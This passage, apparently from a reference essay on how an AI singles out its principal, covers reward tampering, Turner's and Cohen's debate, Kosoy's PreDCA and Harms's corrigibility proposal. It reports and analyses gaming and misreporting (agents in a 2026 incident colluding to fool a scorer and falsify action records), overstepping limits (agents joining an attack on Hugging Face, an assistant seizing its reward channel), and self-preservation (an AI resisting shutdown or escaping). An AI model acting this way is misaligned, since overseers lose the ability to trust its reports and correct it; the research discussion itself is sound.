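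The calculation so far ignores the possibility that Alice will notice the test and switch the assistant off. Without a test, the assistant's expected total is 700. If it tests and Alice doesn't notice, its expected total is the average of 1,000 and 700, which is 850, minus what it loses by running the test. The test is then worth the risk as long as the chance of being switched off is below about 17.5 per cent. Alice can therefore deter the test by watching closely, but this also gives the assistant a reason to run it where she can't see. If the test confirms the hypothesis, the assistant can get 1,000 by seizing the channel instead of 700, so seizing it is worth any risk of shutdown below 30 per cent.

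### Changing how the agent judges its plans

Besides short horizons, the remedies Cohen discusses include making agents risk-averse and having them imitate people. He and Hutter also suggest that governments might ban agents that use extensive computation for long-term planning in environments that include humans. Another approach is to change how the agent scores plans that involve tampering.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of interference. Reward function (RF) tampering changes the rule that turns inputs into reward. RF-input tampering leaves the rule alone and feeds it misleading inputs. On Alice's phone, the rule is that the reward equals the slider's position. An assistant tampers with the rule if it rewrites the software so that the reward is always 1, and with the input if it moves the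 slider.

The remedy for the first kind is current-RF optimization, which Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, present as a design principle. An ordinary planner scores each future moment by the reward function that will be in force at that moment. If s₁, s₂, … are the states of the world at successive steps and R₁, R₂, … are the functions in force at those steps, it maximises the expected value of

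R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …

The repaired planner scores every future state by today's function:

R₁(s₁) + R₁(s₂) + R₁(s₃) + …

Suppose the assistant considers rewriting the software with 1,000 steps left. It predicts that it would then stop working and that Alice would move the slider down to 0.2. An ordinary planner scores this plan at 1,000, because the new rule returns 1 at every step whatever Alice does. The repaired planner applies the current rule to the predicted slider position and scores the plan at 200. It leaves the software alone because honest work scores 700.

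If Alice wants to change the rule tomorrow, today's rule may score the results badly, which gives the assistant a reason to stop her. Designers can remove that reason by having the assistant plan as though the rule will never change, so that protecting the rule never makes a plan score better. The assistant can also still move the slider, since today's rule gives a reward of 1 when the slider is at the top.

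Everitt and colleagues analyse both problems with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with a node for each relevant quantity and arrows showing what affects what. The agent's decisions and the quantity it maximises have their own kinds of node. Tampering can serve the agent's goal only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through the thing tampered with, to what it maximises. An ordinary planner has one such path through the rule and another through the slider. Current-RF optimization removes the path through the rule, because the assistant's actions can't change what the rule was when it made the plan.

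To remove the assistant's incentive to move the slider itself, the designer can have it maximise its estimate of Alice's satisfaction and treat the slider only as evidence. Moving the slider doesn't make Alice any happier, and the assistant knows who moved it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that combining design principles for the two kinds of tampering can keep both from becoming instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only as a means to something else.

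The second repair solves the channel problem, but it requires the assistant to already have an internal representation of Alice. Designs without a reward channel also require this, and it is hard to guarantee. The diagrams also show only what an agent would have reason to do if it maximised the quantity marked on the graph, not whether training would produce such an agent.

### Does a trained agent want reward?

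In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward changes an agent during training but usually doesn't become what the agent wants afterwards. His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the thoughts the robot was having just before, which were mostly about rubbish and bins. Even when the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it has no reason to press the button itself, because thoughts about pressing it have never been rewarded.

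One could object that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for everything that reliably comes with reward. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. He makes the same comparison with evolution as Christiano.

Turner concludes that a robot that cares about clean floors would probably keep away from the button, because it could foresee that pressing the button would make it care about buttons instead and leave the floors dirty. Quintin Pope, whom Turner credits with helping to shape the idea, remarks that the robot might still want control of the button to prevent anyone from changing its values. The trainer would then lose control of the feedback channel to a robot that has no interest in reward.

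If Turner is right, defining the principal as whoever controls the feedback channel gives the wrong answer for most trained agents, because they don't pursue reward and so don't serve whoever sends it. They don't necessarily serve Alice either. Her ratings might produce an assistant that cares about her, or one that cares about tidy inboxes and, like the machine that could only fetch oranges, has no principal.

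Cohen had heard this objection by the time of the interview, and he suggests avoiding the word "reward". He argues that an agent facing one new video game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and that it can interfere with whatever it observes. He also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any human without trying to. In his view, saying that a chess program "just wants to win" means that it is convinced of the distal hypothesis, so the third assumption fails for Turner's robot. His reply is stronger for agents that must discover what counts as success in each new situation than for a robot that has only ever had one job.

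The two positions disagree less than they seem to. Turner limited his essay to model-free policy gradients, a common family of methods in which the agent adjusts its behaviour directly rather than planning with a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would seize its reward, and he suspects that the key factor is how much an agent searches at run time. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question that asks for proofs or experiments to settle the matter, reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

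Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had assumed that agents start training with no concept of reward, so there would be no thoughts about it to reinforce. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. In a later essay on TurnTrout, he says he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward.

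He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a "reward optimizer", which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task for no reward. A system would count against this prediction if it made that choice more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal, without anyone having trained or told it to maximise reward.

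### Models that pursue the grader

Language models often cheat on tests, and researchers usually call this "reward hacking". Turner thinks the term conflates two behaviors. One is specification gaming, as when a model writes the expected answers into its program so that the program passes the tests without working. The other is reward tampering, in which a model alters the mechanism that computes its reward. He thinks almost all the behavior observed so far is specification gaming.

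Turner's main evidence is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which researchers tried to lead a Claude model gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,000. That rate is reassuring for a single task but less so for a training run with millions of episodes, and it comes from a model that is now two years old.

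Specification gaming harms the person who set the task. METR (2025), an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced AI systems, used simple methods for monitoring models' written reasoning to catalogue the cheating in its own evaluations. It found that the models knew users didn't intend them to cheat and cheated anyway. The models seem to fail the counterfactual test proposed earlier, since an assistant acting for the user's sake should stop when it learns that the user doesn't want what it is doing. So the aim behind the cheating depended on something other than the user's wishes.

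It is hard to tell what a model wants from what it writes. Turner warns that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may value reward for itself, but it may instead want reward as a means to something else, use the word loosely to mean doing well, or be repeating how AIs talk in its training data.

Learning to cheat may also change how a model behaves when there is nothing to cheat at. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit flaws in its real training tasks, mainly in programming, also misbehaved in unrelated situations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom investigated the same effect at the UK AI Security Institute, outside a company's production training, and published their code. A reader of their post noted that misalignment rates were low on all but one evaluation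 and that the error bars were fairly wide. The reader also saw an apparent conflict with Anthropic's findings, because the Institute's runs had the highest average rate of misalignment when the prompt openly asked the model to hack.

The effect is therefore less certain than its name suggests. If it is real, these models haven't simply replaced one principal with another, because a model that served only the grader would have no reason to misbehave where there was no grader.

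The largest case so far happened outside any planned experiment, in July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, each in an environment meant to be isolated. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, reports that roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and used them to collaborate on large projects to fool the automated scorer. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), which investigated the incident with Redwood, dates the first cheating projects to 8 July and the start of the attack to 11 July.

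The agents had a general way to cheat within hours. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they went further because they had read the paper describing the exercises and wrongly believed that the scorer would fail any agent that had plainly cheated to get an answer. They therefore tried to make their answers look legitimate, including by manipulating the scorer and the records of their own actions. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' reasoning, and looked for each agent's reason for joining the attack. The most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so as to trick or tamper with it, and SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the report's judgement that understanding the scorer seemed to be the primary motive. Some agents wanted solutions to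 particular exercises or shared credentials.

The finding about motives needs some caution because it rests on what agents wrote while reasoning, and almost all the data came from a single week. Commenters on the *Brief independent investigation* pointed out that the investigators couldn't query the internal model behind most of the activity, and that they relied on OpenAI's own models to read the transcripts, including one that had played a small part in the incident. However, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also supports the broad picture. It puts reward hacking first among its lessons for alignment and calls it a common problem in training and evaluations.

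The incident doesn't settle the dispute between Turner and Cohen. Trying to tamper with a scorer is closer to reward tampering than writing expected answers into a program is. But Turner's criterion requires a clear choice between the task and the reward, and many of these agents didn't have one. One commenter cites the report's estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be broken in the intended way. Cohen had doubted that agents too weak to take over the world would interfere with their feedback, since people would switch them off for it, but these agents interfered despite being far too weak to take over.

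It is also unclear whom the agents were serving. OpenAI ran the exercises and controlled the real scorer, but the agents were trying to satisfy a stricter scorer that they had read about, and they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They also don't seem to have each been working only for their own score. Some deliberately ended their runs and submitted early so that the others could learn how the scorer responded, which an agent that cared only about its own reward would have had no reason to do.

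## How could an AI's model of the world single out one particular human?

One repair for reward tampering was to make Alice's satisfaction the assistant's goal and have the assistant treat her ratings as evidence of how satisfied she is. The goal then has to refer to Alice, a woman somewhere in the world, and it is hard to see how anyone would specify it. The assistant receives only keystrokes, pixels and sound. From these it builds a world model, an internal picture of how the world is and how it works, using concepts it learned itself. Nobody has labelled the parts of this model, so a developer can't simply look up the part that represents Alice and connect the goal to it.

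Suppose the developer finds a part of the assistant's world model that becomes active whenever Alice is involved. It may stand for Alice, for whoever writes from her account, or for messages in her style. If only Alice has ever used the account, all three interpretations fit everything the assistant has observed.

More data helps an AI identify a person, but may never make the identification certain. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) treats physical things as abstract concepts, because we form our ideas of them from a finite number of observations. It argues that a system can link a physical thing to a digital identity in finite time and with finite resources, but may be unable to find out in finite time whether it has succeeded. The link needs continual checking and is "only valid until falsified". An assistant might therefore identify the right person on the first day and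 still never be able to safely stop checking.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes the general difficulty by asking what the concepts in someone's head point to. In programming, a pointer is a value that gives the location of something else.

He models a person as an ideally rational agent whose world model consists of variables linked by cause and effect. A few of these are observations, such as the light reaching the eye. The rest are latent variables, which the agent has to infer, such as trees, cars and other people. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and its utility depends mostly on latent variables. For example, people want others to be happy, which is different from wanting to see smiling faces. The pointers problem is to find out which things, if any, in the world or in another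 agent's world model correspond to these latent variables, and to say what "correspond" means.

Wentworth illustrates the danger with an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, there is a genocide in an obscure country. Most of the pictures don't show it, so people rank that world as highly as the others. If a few pictures show mass graves in news broadcasts, and people rank those low, the AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. It would then have learned what affects people's estimate of how good a world is, but people care about the world itself.

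Some concepts, such as ghosts, correspond to nothing in the world. A person may want ghosts to be happy, but an AI that knows there are no ghosts cannot make them happy. Wentworth thinks many latent variables do correspond to something, though. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells you about the others, so even an alien with a very different world model would probably have a concept of trees.

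Wentworth writes about the things people value, but the same problem arises for the person who values them. Alice is a latent variable in the assistant's world model. She causes some of its sensor readings, and the assistant infers her from them, but she isn't a collection of readings. She still exists when she goes on holiday and the readings stop, and they can continue without her if Mallory logs in as her. By Wentworth's standard she is a fairly easy case, since knowing that she has broken her arm helps to predict her typing, her diary and her pharmacy bills. Unfortunately, "whoever uses Alice's account" is also useful for prediction, and a good world model will contain both concepts.

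One commenter on the post argued that an advanced AI would understand English, so we could tell it what we mean. Wentworth replied that the AI also has to act on what it understands. Suppose its training has made it maximise how often he presses a button, and he promises to press the button if it designs a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what he wants and still give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until after he has pressed the button. The commenter suggested treating this as a separate problem of motivation, which is the problem with the assistant that knows all about Alice but whose aim is tied to the message slot. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) also separates several related issues that readers had grouped under one name.

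### Kosoy's proposal

In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way for an AI to find its principal without anyone having to point. She called it PreDCA, for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. The AI has no reward button and no channel through which the user specifies a goal. It looks for the user in its own model of the world and works out what the user wants. The procedure has five steps:

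1. Find out which programs the world is running.
2. Score each program for how much it behaves like an agent with a goal.
3. Keep the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. Kosoy calls these its precursors.
4. Select the human user from among the precursors.
5. Infer the user's goals from their behaviour before the AI existed, and pursue those goals.

Here, "program" has a broad sense that includes whatever Alice's brain does to turn what she sees and hears into actions. The world runs this program wherever Alice is.

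### Finding the programs

The first step depends on an earlier theory from Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021). Standard theories of learning agents describe the world from the agent's own point of view, as a rule for predicting what it will observe next. Kosoy explains the problem with this in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. If someone throws a towel over the camera, such an agent may seriously consider that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels go black. "All pixels black" is a very short description of its input, so adding this exception to a hypothesis hardly makes the hypothesis more complicated. Because its hypotheses concern only its own observations, the agent also can't ask what happened before it existed, including who made it.

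Kosoy and Appel have the AI describe the world from a bird's-eye view, with no special place for itself. The AI knows its own source code. Given a hypothesis about the world, it looks for where that code is running and expects to observe the inputs the code receives there.

The AI tests whether the world is running some other program by checking whether the world would look different if the program had a different output. For example, suppose a program can output 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. These probabilities differ by 0.7, so a theorem of Kosoy and Appel implies that the probability that the program is *not* running is at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the output made no difference to the lamp or to anything else, this upper limit would be 1, and the AI would have no evidence that the program was running.

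This test works only if the AI can be uncertain about a program's output in a way that ordinary probabilities don't capture. With ordinary probabilities, the test gives the useless result that nearly every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions and the agent judges each plan by the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan.

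The test can show that a program is certainly running, but not that it certainly isn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small feature that depends on the program. So an AI looking for its principal may be able to use the test to establish that Alice is there, but not that nobody else is.

### Scoring an agent and its goal

A running program might be a person, a thermostat or the weather. To tell them apart, Kosoy measures how well a program G achieves a goal U compared with behaving at random. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation, and the score is

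g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[ a random policy does at least as well as G on U ].

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* defines this probability as the chance that a random policy's loss is no greater than the agent's. Few random policies can match a capable agent, so the probability is small and the agent's g is large.

This score is not enough to identify a goal, because anything is perfectly good at doing exactly what it does. A table is unbeatable at being that very table. Kosoy therefore subtracts a penalty, K(U), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the goal. The difference, g − K, measures how agent-like G is when we take its goal to be U. It also measures how believable the goal is, since the probability that G has goal U is proportional to

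2^(−K(U)) / Pr[ a random policy does at least as well as G on U ] = 2^(g − K).

Each additional point in g − K therefore doubles the odds in favour of a goal.

This example is original to this reference. Alice's canteen offers a choice of two dishes on each of 20 days. On ten of the days, only one dish contains meat, and she always takes the other. On the remaining ten days, neither dish contains meat. A random policy that tosses a coin each day has a 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of avoiding meat as well as Alice does, so g is 10 bits. We assume that specifying the goal "avoid meat" takes 4 bits.

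| Possible goal | Random policies that do as well | g | K | g − K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid meat | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Make exactly these 20 choices | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Avoid meat until 2090, then eat only veal | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

The goal that lists her choices fits them more tightly, so its g is 10 bits higher, but it takes 16 more bits to specify. That makes "avoid meat" 2⁶ = 64 times as probable. The veal goal is longer than "avoid meat" and fits her behaviour no better. A 20-bit goal would need a g of 26 to be as probable as "avoid meat", meaning only about one random policy in 67 million could do as well.

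A reader of the proposal worried that the penalty might not be enough. The goal "do whatever this brain would do", followed by a full description of Alice's brain, carries a fixed penalty, while her choices keep accumulating. If the description takes a million bits and meat is at issue on half the days, this absurd goal will overtake "avoid meat" after about two million choices.

Kosoy and Appel suggest avoiding this by giving more weight to policies with short descriptions when choosing random policies. A policy that copies Alice's brain then has a probability of at least about 2 to the power of minus one million, so g can't rise much above a million, and the penalty cancels it. But "always take the dish without meat" is also a short policy, so random policies would often match Alice in the canteen, and the goal of avoiding meat would lose most of its score too. With this weighting, a goal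 scores highly only if it is short to state but hard to achieve, such as winning at chess.

### Cats, aliens and the user

An agent H is a precursor of the AI if H could have done something that would have stopped the AI's code from ever running. Alice, who pressed the button that started the AI, is a precursor because she could have chosen not to press it. Her cat is also a precursor, since it could have gnawed through the power cable, and so are distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth long ago. H doesn't need to have considered stopping the AI or had any reason to.

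This allows very many agents to be precursors, but it excludes any agent that exists only because of what the AI does. Without this exclusion, the AI could build a robot that was easy to please and make the robot its user.

Kosoy suggests two kinds of rule for selecting the user. The first is a rough classifier that should tell humans from other agents, such as cats, using each agent's intelligence score, the computing resources it uses and perhaps a simple model from neuroscience.

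The second kind of rule selects the agent that is causally nearest to the AI. Starting from the AI's origin, we can trace everything its actions could affect. From a later moment, we can trace back everything that could have affected the AI by then. An agent in both regions can receive something from the AI and send something back between those two times. Alice reads the screen and types a reply within seconds. A reply from an alien four light-years away would take at least eight years, because no signal travels faster than light. The user is roughly the precursor that can complete the round trip soonest. This rule excludes the aliens but not a cat sitting beside the loudspeaker, so neither kind of rule is enough alone.

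To measure the connection, Kosoy imagines one agent acting at random and asks how much the other's observations would reveal about those actions. The connection from the AI to Alice is nearly perfect, because she can see every symbol the AI displays. The connection from Alice to the AI is weaker, because the AI can't detect every nerve signal in her brain. Kosoy therefore suggests fixing a time in which only the user could plausibly complete the round trip, then choosing the agent with the strongest connection.

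In the terms used earlier, PreDCA defines the principal by identity and provides a method for finding that person. If Mallory steals Alice's password a year after Alice sets up her assistant, Alice remains its principal, because the theft doesn't change who started it. If Alice texts from a stranger's phone without her password, she is still the principal, and the text is only evidence about what is going on. In the case of the intercepted package, the rules select Mallory, who set the assistant up, which matches the earlier verdict.

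Once the AI has found the user, it infers their goals with the same score, choosing the U that maximizes g − K. It uses only what the user did before the AI existed. Since it can't change the past, it has nothing to gain by manipulating the user into wanting something easier to achieve. There is also no reward signal to tamper with. If several people qualify, the AI can pursue some combination of their goals.

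### How a simulation could replace the principal

Mallory has to send a message to deceive an assistant. Kosoy worries most about a case where the AI arrives at the wrong principal by its own reasoning, without anyone sending it a message.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes a superintelligent AI called Kappa and an agent called Mu in a hypothetical universe. To influence our world, Mu runs simulations of Kappa's surroundings. Kappa can't know in advance whether it is in our world or in a simulation. If Kappa describes the world from its own point of view, it needs a rule for translating the state of the universe into what its sensors show. In our universe that rule is long and messy, but Mu can design the simulation so that the rule is short. Because Kappa prefers simple hypotheses, it may become overwhelmingly confident that it is in the simulation.

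Each extra bit of description length halves a hypothesis's starting probability. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the true one, Kappa starts out thinking it 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, and nothing Kappa sees will correct this as long as both hypotheses predict the same observations. Mu can then make the simulation depart from reality at a chosen moment, so that Kappa takes an irreversible step that benefits Mu. This can happen even if Mu doesn't exist, provided Kappa understands well enough what such agents would want.

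Suppose Kappa follows PreDCA and believes it is in Mu's simulation. Mu could have prevented Kappa from existing by not running the simulation, so Mu is a precursor. Mu may also see everything Kappa does and control everything Kappa observes, which would make Mu a nearer precursor than Alice, who on this hypothesis is only a figure in the simulation. Even if Kappa applied PreDCA correctly, it would infer and pursue the goals of Mu, who doesn't exist.

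The bird's-eye view gives some protection, because it removes the translation rule that Mu exploits. In Kosoy's original outline, the AI also checks each hypothesis for precursors that are definitely not humans, animals or earlier AIs, and discards the hypothesis if it finds one. Applied strictly, this check could discard the true hypothesis, which may include aliens who could have invaded. She therefore proposes classing humans as benign, agents like Mu as malign, and other non-human agents in the AI's real past as irrelevant. The AI then discards a hypothesis only if it finds a malign precursor.

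Kosoy also conjectures that the problem might solve itself. If Alice and the AI live in the same universe, can each see what the other sees, and start from compatible assumptions, they should reach compatible beliefs. A simulation good enough to fool the AI indefinitely would have to contain a detailed Alice, who would have the same reason to believe it was real. The AI should therefore settle on hypotheses in which Alice exists and is clearly its user. But Kosoy notes that a simulation might contain only a crude Alice, and that the conjectured theorem might hold only if Alice and the AI already have similar goals, which would make the argument circular.

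One commenter suspected that trouble could also arise in how the AI revises its hypotheses. A practical AI would use shortcuts, and a flaw in them might favour hypotheses that misrepresent the user in some small but consequential way. Kosoy replied that she has in mind an algorithm that provably, or at least conjecturally, converges on the correct hypothesis. Her reply meets the objection only if somebody finds such an algorithm and it can run on a real computer.

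### Objections to the selection rules

The rules in the fourth step look ad hoc, because they don't follow from the meaning of "principal" and Kosoy seems to have added them to exclude particular intruders. She admits that she has no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, because this requires knowledge from outside computer science. She defends the rules by arguing that they support each other. If causal nearness already excludes almost everyone, the classifier only has to tell Alice from the cat and detect malign simulators.

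Nearness raises another difficulty when the AI is a commercial product. The engineers who first ran the model were closer to its origin than any customer was. If the AI began to exist when they ran it, PreDCA may select an engineer as the principal of Alice's assistant, but if each copy begins when a customer sets it up, PreDCA selects Alice. The definition of a precursor refers to the AI's source code running, and the same code may run in many places, so somebody has to decide what counts as this AI's origin. The question hardly arises in the case Kosoy had in mind, a single superintelligence whose makers are its users.

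### Are the user's goals frozen?

If the AI learns only from what Alice did before it existed, it may hold her to views she has since abandoned. Suppose she starts eating meat a year after setting up the assistant. A good helper would notice the change, as in the apples example, but PreDCA seems to rule this out.

If the AI infers the right goal from Alice's past, it can keep that goal fixed and still respond to changes in what she wants. The goal can concern how her life goes, including whether she gets what she will want at the time. If she has always disliked it when people bring her what she used to order, the simplest goal that fits her past may well include respect for her later choices. The AI can use new evidence about the present to pursue this goal, just as it can check the weather before booking her a picnic.

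This reply works better for changes in food preferences than for deeper changes in values. Someone who had never thought about the treatment of animals may come to think it matters enormously, and their earlier behaviour may contain no sign of this. PreDCA therefore allows for moral progress only if people's existing goals include a wish to let their values develop and the AI can detect that wish in their past behaviour.

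A related weakness, which Kosoy acknowledges, is that the AI wouldn't be corrigible, meaning disposed to let its principal correct it, change it and switch it off. Once it is confident that it has identified the user and their goals, it will defer to the user only as far as those goals require. If Alice says it has misunderstood her, it will treat her objection as something that happened after the cut-off. Kosoy answers that corrigibility is so poorly specified that a complete theory of alignment might do without it. She also hopes that tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning would reveal a mistake before anyone had to rely on the AI accepting correction. Safety would then depend heavily on the inspection, because a mistake about who the user is would be as hard to correct afterwards as one about their goals.

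### Can behaviour reveal the goals?

Even a complete record of Alice's behaviour leaves much of what she wants undetermined. To use Wentworth's example, she may care about the happiness of people she will never meet or affect, but nothing she does can show it. A similar problem arises in mathematics. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research programme, questioned one of its conjectures about utility functions and their optimal policies. Kosoy agreed that it was false as stated, because one can change a utility function so that everything becomes worthless after some action the agent never takes, and the agent's behaviour remains optimal. She suggested several ways to repair the conjecture.

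PreDCA fills such gaps by choosing the simplest goal that fits. This sensibly rejects goals like eating only veal from 2090, but a person's real goals may be more complicated than needed to explain their behaviour so far. For example, a woman's real goal might be "avoid meat unless my grandmother cooked it". If her grandmother never cooks during the period on record, the AI will choose the simpler goal "avoid meat".

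The underlying theory also limits what goals a person can have. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, goals concern which computations the world runs and what they output, and a condition called the monotonicity principle requires that running more computations never makes things worse. The total destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst possible outcome, and creating an additional, separate world can never be bad. Many people would disagree, because they can imagine lives worse than death and worlds it would be better not to create.

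When a commenter asked how the theory could then model humans, Kosoy replied that, in short, she didn't know. In a review of the work a year later, she called this the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. This is a serious problem for PreDCA because if Alice would rather not exist than live in permanent agony, the AI may be unable to represent her goals correctly, however well it has identified her.

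The definition of a precursor is also unfinished. To test whether Alice could have prevented the AI, we must suppose that she acted differently. But if a hypothesis already implies that she creates the AI, supposing that she doesn't contradicts the hypothesis, and the test gives no clear answer. The definition may therefore miss the most obvious precursor, the person who creates the AI. Kosoy proposes testing slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave open whether Alice creates the AI. She lists possible conceptual holes in this definition among her main concerns.

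### Revisions since 2022

In her review of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew of for solving alignment. By 2023 she had renamed it Physicalist Superimitation, and in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she still described it as a "hypothesized" protocol, designed to learn the user's values reliably and act on them. One reviewer of the agenda complained that it had more problems ready to work on than researchers to work on them.

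In her online notes, *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy proposes the name "metacosmology" for the study of what intelligent life might arise under other simple laws of nature, what it would want and what resources it would have. This knowledge might help design an "atheist prior", a set of starting assumptions that excludes simulation hypotheses, though she thinks this might be very difficult in practice. Studying metacosmology could also do harm, because the more a superintelligent AI knows about it, the more it may be at risk from imagined simulators.

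In the same notes, Kosoy says she expects a full superintelligence to be easier to align, through Physicalist Superimitation or something like it, than an AI confined to a few narrow tasks. Many of her colleagues assume the opposite. Her view makes more sense if the principal has to be found in a world model, since an AI that knows only how to design machines might have no concept of Alice for its goal to refer to.

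Recent work has mostly been on the foundations. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy had by March 2026 asked for funding to hire a third researcher for her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. The proposal includes Physicalist Superimitation as one candidate among possible alignment protocols. The funding site lists the proposal as not funded, with nothing raised. The recent papers on Kosoy's author page concern how well agents can learn and make decisions when their models of the world are imprecise. An AI would need such results before it could trust its search for the user, but they don't determine which of the precursors is the user.

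## Is the principal a person, a person at one moment, or an office?

Even if the assistant knows which human is Alice, it still has to decide what counts as her will. Alice may be sober on Thursday and drunk on Friday. She may come to want things she would once have hated, and an order she gives at work may be her employer's rather than her own.

### Correction as an AI's only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2024 that developers train an AI to be corrigible and to have no other ultimate goal, a strategy he calls Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). In his informal definition, a corrigible agent treats itself as a flawed tool and tries to empower its principal to fix the agent's flaws and mistakes. He argues that if an AI also valued ethics for its own sake, and its idea of ethics was slightly wrong, it might resist anyone who tried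 to change that idea.

This goal differs from Christiano's. In one of Harms's examples, Alice has written on her blog that ice cream cheers her up. One day when she is sad, she sends her agent out for groceries. Ice cream isn't on the list, but a sale leaves the agent with money to spare. An agent that aimed to do what Alice wants would buy ice cream, but a corrigible agent wouldn't, because it responds to her attempts to direct it and doesn't pursue her deeper wishes unless she asks it to.

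The choice of principal matters a great deal because the agent will obey its principal in almost anything. If the principal orders a bioweapon, the agent should check repeatedly that the principal understands the consequences, and then build it. Harms therefore imagines a principal such as the consensus of five people whom governments have chosen for their wisdom, benevolence and stability. Everyone else who deals with the AI is a user, and the principal can tell the AI to help users within limits. This gives users an obvious reason to impersonate the principal, so Harms argues that nobody should widely deploy a dangerously intelligent AI that can't tell people apart perfectly.

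*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) sets out a programme of experiments that would compare several ways for a language model to store its understanding of its principal, including a written prompt, adjusted weights and an external memory. In an October 2025 interview, Harms noted that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal. The case for it still rests on arguments and imagined examples.

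Harms defines the principal as a specific person or group and rejects definitions by channel or credential. He thinks making an AI corrigible to a developer console would probably end in disaster. A corrigible agent has to be honest with its principal and avoid manipulating them, and it makes little sense to be honest with a console. If the agent instead owes honesty to whoever is typing, it has to consider that person's beliefs and wishes to avoid deceiving them, and it is then no longer treating the console as its principal.

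### Four mistakes about the principal

Harms thinks an AI can learn to recognise a particular human about as easily as it can learn to recognise a car. Recognition is still a judgement of probability, which comes between the principal's order and the AI's obedience, and an attacker can exploit it. He describes four mistakes an otherwise corrigible AI might make, and guesses, with low confidence, how each would turn out:

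- The AI thinks every other agent is its principal. Its developers tell it to shut down, and it obeys because they are among its principals.
- The AI thinks its principal is the human who generated its training data, and that nobody fits this description any more. It suspects an error and shuts down.
- The AI thinks its principal is Alice, when it should be the consensus of Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice, one hopes, tells it to shut down so that the three of them can fix the mistake.
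- The AI thinks its principal is an idealised future version of Alice. The present Alice isn't that person, so it resists when she tries to switch it off, and it may try to escape into space. After a long conversation with her, it agrees that there was probably an error and shuts down.

All four stories end with a shutdown, but the third does so only because Alice gives up sole control of a very powerful machine. If the AI had mistaken Mallory for its principal, he would have no reason to correct it. This is a problem for one of Harms's main hopes, that an imperfectly corrigible AI will help its principal make it more corrigible, so that its early flaws gradually disappear. He pictures true corrigibility as the bottom of a basin into which nearby designs roll, but an AI with the wrong principal takes its corrections from the wrong person. Harms suspects that such mistakes will often get corrected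 anyway, though he calls this one of the weaker points of his strategy and expects some of the mistakes to be catastrophic if the AI isn't already fully corrigible.

The fourth mistake is close to something Christiano recommends, since his idealised sense of wanting also depends on what a better-informed Alice would want. An AI that serves this better-informed Alice may treat the actual Alice, who knows less, as an obstacle.

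The AI's concept of a person may also change as it learns. In another of Harms's stories, an agent that has always thought of its principal as one continuing individual begins to distinguish his body, his memories, his values and his legal identity. "What he wants" then becomes ambiguous. Harms thinks the agent should stay as close as it can to its old concept and warn the principal. If he can't follow the explanation, it should write down its thoughts and shut down, to avoid steering him towards an answer.

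### The right body and the wrong process

A reader who signs as Marcello argued that an AI might identify the right human body, reliably enough to point a robot arm at it, and still be wrong about which process in that body is its principal. He imagined a sequence of images that changes the preferences of anyone who sees it. If Alice is the principal and sees the images, we would want the AI to regard her as a damaged version of its principal. But the AI might think that she is still fully its principal, and that she had always preferred to want something different if she saw those images.

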